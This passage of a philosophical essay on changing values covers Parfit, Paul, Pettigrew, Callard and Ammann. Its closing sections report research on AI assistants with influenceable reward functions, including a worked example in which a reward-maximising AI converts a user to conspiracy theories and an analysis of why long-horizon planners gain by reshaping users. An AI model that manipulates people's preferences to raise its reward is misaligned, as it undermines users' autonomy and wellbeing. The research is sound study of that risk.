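| Ms. Bell | No | Yes, as far as she can judge | No | No |
| Violinist | No | Yes | No | Apparently not |

Most people would judge parenthood and the pill differently, but the first three tests give the same result for both. If the earlier self must approve, the woman can't become a parent, and if the later self's approval is enough, the violinist may take the pill. Requiring both selves to approve rules out all four changes.

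A person can also approve of a change beforehand and regret it afterwards. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. The book would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

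Giving the earlier self the final word raises another problem. When Parfit was young, he strongly wanted to be a poet, and he later asked whether that gave him any reason to write poems once the desire had gone. It seems not to. As Franklin-Hall observes, someone whose basic values have changed must regard the new ones as better justified, so the old ones carry no weight for her now. The nobleman's wife is in a harder position because she made her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged man is asking her to break it.

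### Values a person can no longer understand

In Ms. Bell's case, other people have to decide which of her values count. Some philosophers hold that only her present attitudes bear on her interests. Others, including Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska, think her present outlook has sole authority until she loses some important capacity, after which her earlier values count again. In Jaworska's later work, that capacity is the ability to care about anything.

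Franklin-Hall points out that Jaworska's view, oddly, makes the relevance of Ms. Bell's old wish about the heirlooms depend on what happens to her other concerns. At eighty-five, she still cares about making people happy, so the wish is irrelevant. If by eighty-eight she no longer cares about anything, the wish becomes relevant again.

Franklin-Hall proposes asking separately about each lost value whether the person is answerable for losing it. A person is answerable if she can still understand why she held the value and could reconsider it. Don, for example, always meant to stay a bachelor, but he now has a wife and child and finds his old outlook alien. He can still say what appealed to him about a life without family duties, so his present values count as a revision of his earlier ones. If Ms. Bell can no longer understand why the heirlooms mattered, she has not revised her old value,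 and it keeps some authority alongside the pleasure she now takes in giving.

To weigh the two, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining that Ms. Bell, just before her illness, could observe her present self, sympathise with what that self enjoys, and say what she would want if she were about to take that self's place. This somewhat favours the earlier self, but only someone without the impairment can consider both points of view.

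The proposal explains why dementia differs from an ordinary change of mind, but it doesn't rule out the pill. Franklin-Hall holds that a person who loses all memory of her past is answerable for the values she holds from then on, as long as she can still weigh the reasons for her old ones. A violinist who could still follow an argument for loving music would meet that condition, even though a chemical had changed her mind. Franklin-Hall mentions that freedom from manipulation may be a separate requirement, but sets it aside.

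### Transformative experience and big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like the reluctant parent's "big decisions". A person makes them knowingly, can't undo them, and expects them to change what she believes and wants. In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what a person values. Having a child can be both, in which case the woman couldn't work out the expected utility of parenthood, because she can't imagine what it would be like for her.

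Pettigrew argues that someone deciding whether to have a child can treat her own future utilities as uncertain. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that parenthood will have a utility of 10 for her and a 30 per cent chance that it will have a utility of −5. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so she should have the child if staying childless has a utility of 4. She can estimate the probabilities by studying people like her. Paul objects that basing such a personal choice on statistics about other people is inauthentic because it leaves out her own point of view.

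Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like, and who she would become. She can answer this with her current preferences. But a sufficiently curious violinist could have the same reason to find out what loving gravel is like. Pettigrew's calculation doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that the utilities she would have as a parent should count.

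### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew thinks the utilities of all a person's selves can count, including those of past selves. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of his book, compares a person to a collective of selves in which the present self makes the decisions and will later pass that power to a later self. Its decisions affect later selves, so it owes their values some consideration. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

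His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and conservation suits her better. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, so if she joins the police, she will come to value conformity much more.

| | Past and present Aneri | Later Aneri, if she joins the police | Later Aneri, if she chooses conservation |
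|---|---|---|---|
| Police work | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Conservation work | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose that she ignores her past self, gives her present self a weight of α and gives her later self the rest. Each option is worth the weighted average of what each self who would exist assigns to the life she would actually lead:

Police = 3α + 10(1 − α)

Conservation = 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

She should join the police if α is below 5/7. Police work is worth 6.5 with equal weights, and 4.4 with 80 per cent of the weight on her present self. If she also gave her past self equal weight, it would be worth about 5.3, slightly more than conservation.

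The 1 in the table plays no part in this, because it is the value Aneri would assign, as a police officer, to a conservation job she doesn't have. Pettigrew uses the exclusion of such values to explain why it is a mistake to choose something because you will be glad of it. In one example, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other. Her later approval would therefore support either choice, so her present preference for waiting decides the matter.

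An agent can even have reason to choose an outcome she will like less than the alternative. Suppose a café offers two menus, each consisting of a pill and then a dessert. The first pill makes the customer value lemon sorbet at 8 and chocolate ice cream at 10, and she then gets lemon sorbet. The second makes her value lemon at −10 and chocolate at −8, and she then gets chocolate. She will wish she had the other dessert only if she chooses the first menu. But she will love the dessert on the first menu and hate the one on the second, so if she has no strong view beforehand, she should choose the first.

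The violinist's pill is harder for the theory. Suppose she now values a life of music at 5 and a life of gravel at 0, and the pill would make her value the gravel at L. If her present self has 90 per cent of the weight, the pill is worth 0.1 × L, so she should take it whenever L is above 50. If her later self gets any weight at all, a strong enough pill will outweigh her present wishes.

Pettigrew discusses the case of Fernando, which resembles the nobleman's. Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once retired he would rather keep the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks that selves with values further from the present ones should get less weight, so the retired Fernando's weight falls as his wish for the money becomes more extreme. This approach would protect the violinist too if her later self's weight fell fast enough. If that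 weight were 4/L, for example, the pill would never be worth more than 4.

Such a rule gives the right answer, but the theory doesn't require it. Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that Pettigrew's account of rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. His reasons for favouring closer selves are suggestions about what is reasonable. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now like to spend money on quirky portraits but will prefer to give it to charity when she retires. Pettigrew's argument implies that she should commit herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give more weight to the later, morally better values. Pettigrew could add that consideration to his list, but then the weighted average would mostly reflect a judgment that Fernanda has to make in some other way.

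### Putting two selves on one scale

Pettigrew's method also requires Aneri's selves to measure utility on the same scale, just as the child choosing between banking and medicine needed an exchange rate between the two careers. Dividing all the police officer's utilities by ten would make police work worth 1 to her later self, and no weighting of her selves would then favour joining the police. Subtracting 6 from them would make it worth 4, also too little. The subtraction matters because the police officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so it lowers the value of that option alone. If the same selves existed whatever she did, it would lower both options equally.

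Economists face this problem when they compare different people's utilities. One solution, from John Harsanyi, is for Aneri to imagine being each person involved and rank their situations. If Paul is right, she can't do this for a self she has yet to become. Another solution is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But a man who kept inventing worse tortures would then raise the utility he gets from a lemon ice cream, because each new torture would lower the bottom of his scale.

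Pettigrew explains why Aneri would also fail if she looked for something she will value equally before and after joining the police, such as chocolate ice cream. In his theory, the utility of eating it is an average over the lives in which she eats it, and joining the police would change how she values those lives.

His own solution is to compare differences in value. Suppose Aneri now values being a judge at 10 and being a police officer at 3. If she thinks joining the police would raise the value she places on police work by as much as the current gap between the two jobs, her later self must value it at 10. One more such comparison, about a different outcome, fixes the rest of her later self's scale. People make such judgments about themselves, at least roughly. A police officer who remembers her old feelings is well placed to make them, but Aneri needs the answer before she joins, when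 Paul's difficulty is greatest.

### Acting for a value one only partly grasps

Paul's and Pettigrew's examples involve a jump from one set of values to another. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a more gradual change, which she calls aspiration. For example, a man who falls asleep at a jazz concert may suspect that the music has something he can't yet hear. He listens carefully for weeks, struggles at first, and slowly comes to love it.

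Someone who aspires to love jazz can't give a jazz lover's reason for listening, since he doesn't yet enjoy the music. On Callard's account, he acts on a "proleptic" reason, which rests on a value he can only partly appreciate, and not just on something he already wanted, such as a way to impress a friend. Callard, as quoted by Nora Ammann (2023) in *1. Premise one*, describes this partial appreciation as an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". She considers aspiration a rational way to develop new values.

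Callard's account fits parenthood better than the pill, because the violinist has no inkling of anything worthwhile in sorting gravel. A woman may sense something in her friends' attachment to their children that she doesn't yet understand, and spend time with those children to find out more. At first she neither fully approves of the change in her values nor rejects it, and she can revise her view as she goes.

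But an aspirant's partial grasp of a value can be mistaken. A cult recruiter may tell people that they will understand the cult's value only after joining, and some will think they already glimpse it. An aspirant can't check her partial grasp against the full value until she has acquired it, and by then she may be unable to judge it impartially. Aspiration is therefore easiest to defend when she can stop partway and still cares about other things she can compare the new value with.

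### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts by Ammann, begins by claiming that real changes of value happen, and that not every apparent change is the discovery of a better means to a fixed end. Ammann argues that because human minds are limited, no person starts life with a complete picture of everything she might encounter. She will therefore sometimes meet a situation she has never considered and has no attitude towards. To form an attitude, she has to add to her values or alter them.

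Ammann tests whether a person held a new value all along in some latent form by asking whether she could have developed differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force. If either was possible, her early feeling didn't settle which values she would have as an adult. A woman who once understood honesty as not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people by other means, could likewise have refined the idea differently.

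Ammann's argument is persuasive about people, but it doesn't cover every limited agent. An agent that cared only about pleasure could encounter a kind of music it had never imagined, learn how pleasant it was, and value it accordingly without changing its basic aim. Someone could say the same of a person who learns to love poetry. The argument therefore works only for agents whose deepest values are not already general enough to cover whatever they encounter.

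Ammann then argues that whether a change of values is legitimate depends on how it comes about. The man who taught himself to love jazz changed legitimately. If a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make a woman love jazz, her change is not legitimate. The case of a man whose video app kept recommending clips about jazz until he was obsessed falls between these two. Nobody forced him, but the app's owners wanted his attention and may have exploited compulsive habits.

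Ammann proposes, as a starting point, that legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the process and can slow it, stop it or change its course. This criterion can be applied without deciding whether loving jazz is good, which is useful because the answer may differ under the old and new values.

A commenter objected that a change of values can be illegitimate by Ammann's criterion and still acceptable, because some acceptable changes may not allow correction. Someone who has to cross a hanging bridge may find that stopping halfway would risk injury. Similarly, a person might endorse a change of values, and an idealised, better-informed version of her might endorse it too, although she couldn't interrupt it once it began.

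Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that there is always one idealised self to consult, or that anyone could know what it would accept. Ammann also conceded that insisting on legitimacy means forgoing some good changes, such as instantly making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. The reason for accepting that loss is that much worse changes might happen without such a standard.

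The bridge raises a problem for parenthood, because a parent can't hand the child back once her values begin to shift. She could consent beforehand to a period in which she can't turn back, as a patient does before an anaesthetic, but this wouldn't distinguish her from the violinist, who could consent to the pill in the same way. The two cases still differ because a parent's values change through her dealings with the child, and she can think about the change and resist some of it, whereas the pill gives the violinist nothing to respond to. The soundness of the process therefore depends both on the person's control over it and on whether her new values respond to anything about the things she comes to value.

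### Serving someone whose values one can change

An assistant that helps a person over many years has to decide which of her values to serve, and its help may alter them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes an action and receives a reward at each step, by adding the person's cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, and the function R_θ gives the reward that someone in state θ would assign.

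In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which counts as 0. Bob initially wants never to see them and would score the first exposure at −100. That exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further exposure at 100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him, because the total over three rounds is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that serves the original Bob's values will leave him alone. But if that AI first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will serve the values he has then by keeping him one, and by converting him again if he ever recovers.

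Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose values score the AI's acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI has even more freedom to reshape her |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old values or make her later self miserable |
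| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of her values unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
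| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

The initial-reward objective corresponds to the earlier-self test, and the final-reward objective to the later-self test. Carroll and colleagues show that an assistant can serve the earlier self without preserving that self's values. In their example, adapted from Parfit's would-be poet, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet, and will keep pushing him to continue after he comes to hate the life.

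They also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, an AI that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to change a person if it plans far enough ahead. The proof covers cases with two possible sets of values and an irreversible change between them. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 5 a day for pleasing a man as he is and 8 a day once it has changed him, but loses 30 in the process of changing him. The extra 3 a day makes up for that loss after ten days. A shorter planning horizon would remove this incentive but can create others. An AI that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

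Unambiguous desirability, a strong form of the agreement test, lets the AI follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reachable set of values. Among those policies, the AI chooses one that no alternative can beat by some sets of values without doing worse by others. This guarantees that no possible self is worse off, by its own standards, than if the AI did nothing, but it also gives a veto to selves that only manipulation could produce. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

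Carroll and colleagues note that the AI's influence in the Bob example can be made to seem welcome by changing the story and keeping every number the same. One therefore can't tell from the numbers whether a change was legitimate, just as one couldn't distinguish parenthood from the pill by whether the earlier and later selves approved. Their model also can't directly express a wish about how one's values change, such as a wish to be persuaded but never tricked. They conclude that designers must either limit an AI to giving help that every self would welcome, which may be very little, or make contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable.

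Using the natural course of a person's values as a baseline doesn't avoid such judgments. In Ms. Bell's case, her disease drives that course, and an assistant that followed it would help her give the heirlooms away without asking what they used to mean to her.

Later work is mostly about which influences are acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between people learning what they want and their preferences actually changing through drift, will or transformation. Such changes leave their preferences no better informed than before. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments shift over time, a designer has to understand why. A later judgment should replace an earlier one if it reflects better-formed preferences, but otherwise it may be right to disregard the change.

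In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose judging the whole path of a person's preferences over time. An AI's influence should keep that path coherent, grounded in good information and free of manipulation, and should leave the person able to act under uncertainty. They also require the person to endorse the path on reflection. This again raises the question of which self must endorse it, since the nobleman at fifty might endorse a loss of ideals that he would have condemned at twenty.

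An assistant can also hold a person's values back without meaning to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user with values V, an assistant with an estimate M of those values, and a changing society in which the values E would serve the user best. Leaving out the influence of friends and random fluctuations, their rules are:

V_next = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

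M_next = M + λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant draws the user towards its picture of her, w is how fast she learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. If E moves steadily by v at each step, her values eventually trail behind it by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant trails her surroundings by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 that updates slowly (λ = 0.05) increases this gap to 0.5, while one that updates ten times as fast increases it only to 0.14. The user may not notice the gap, because in this model she trusts the assistant as long as it agrees with her, even when both are out of step with their surroundings.

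The model measures how well a person's values fit the society around her, not whether they are good or whether she would endorse them. A nobleman who kept his socialism while everyone around him grew more conservative would score badly. Tomašev and colleagues draw no ethical conclusion from the score, and acknowledge that resisting one's society is sometimes morally necessary.
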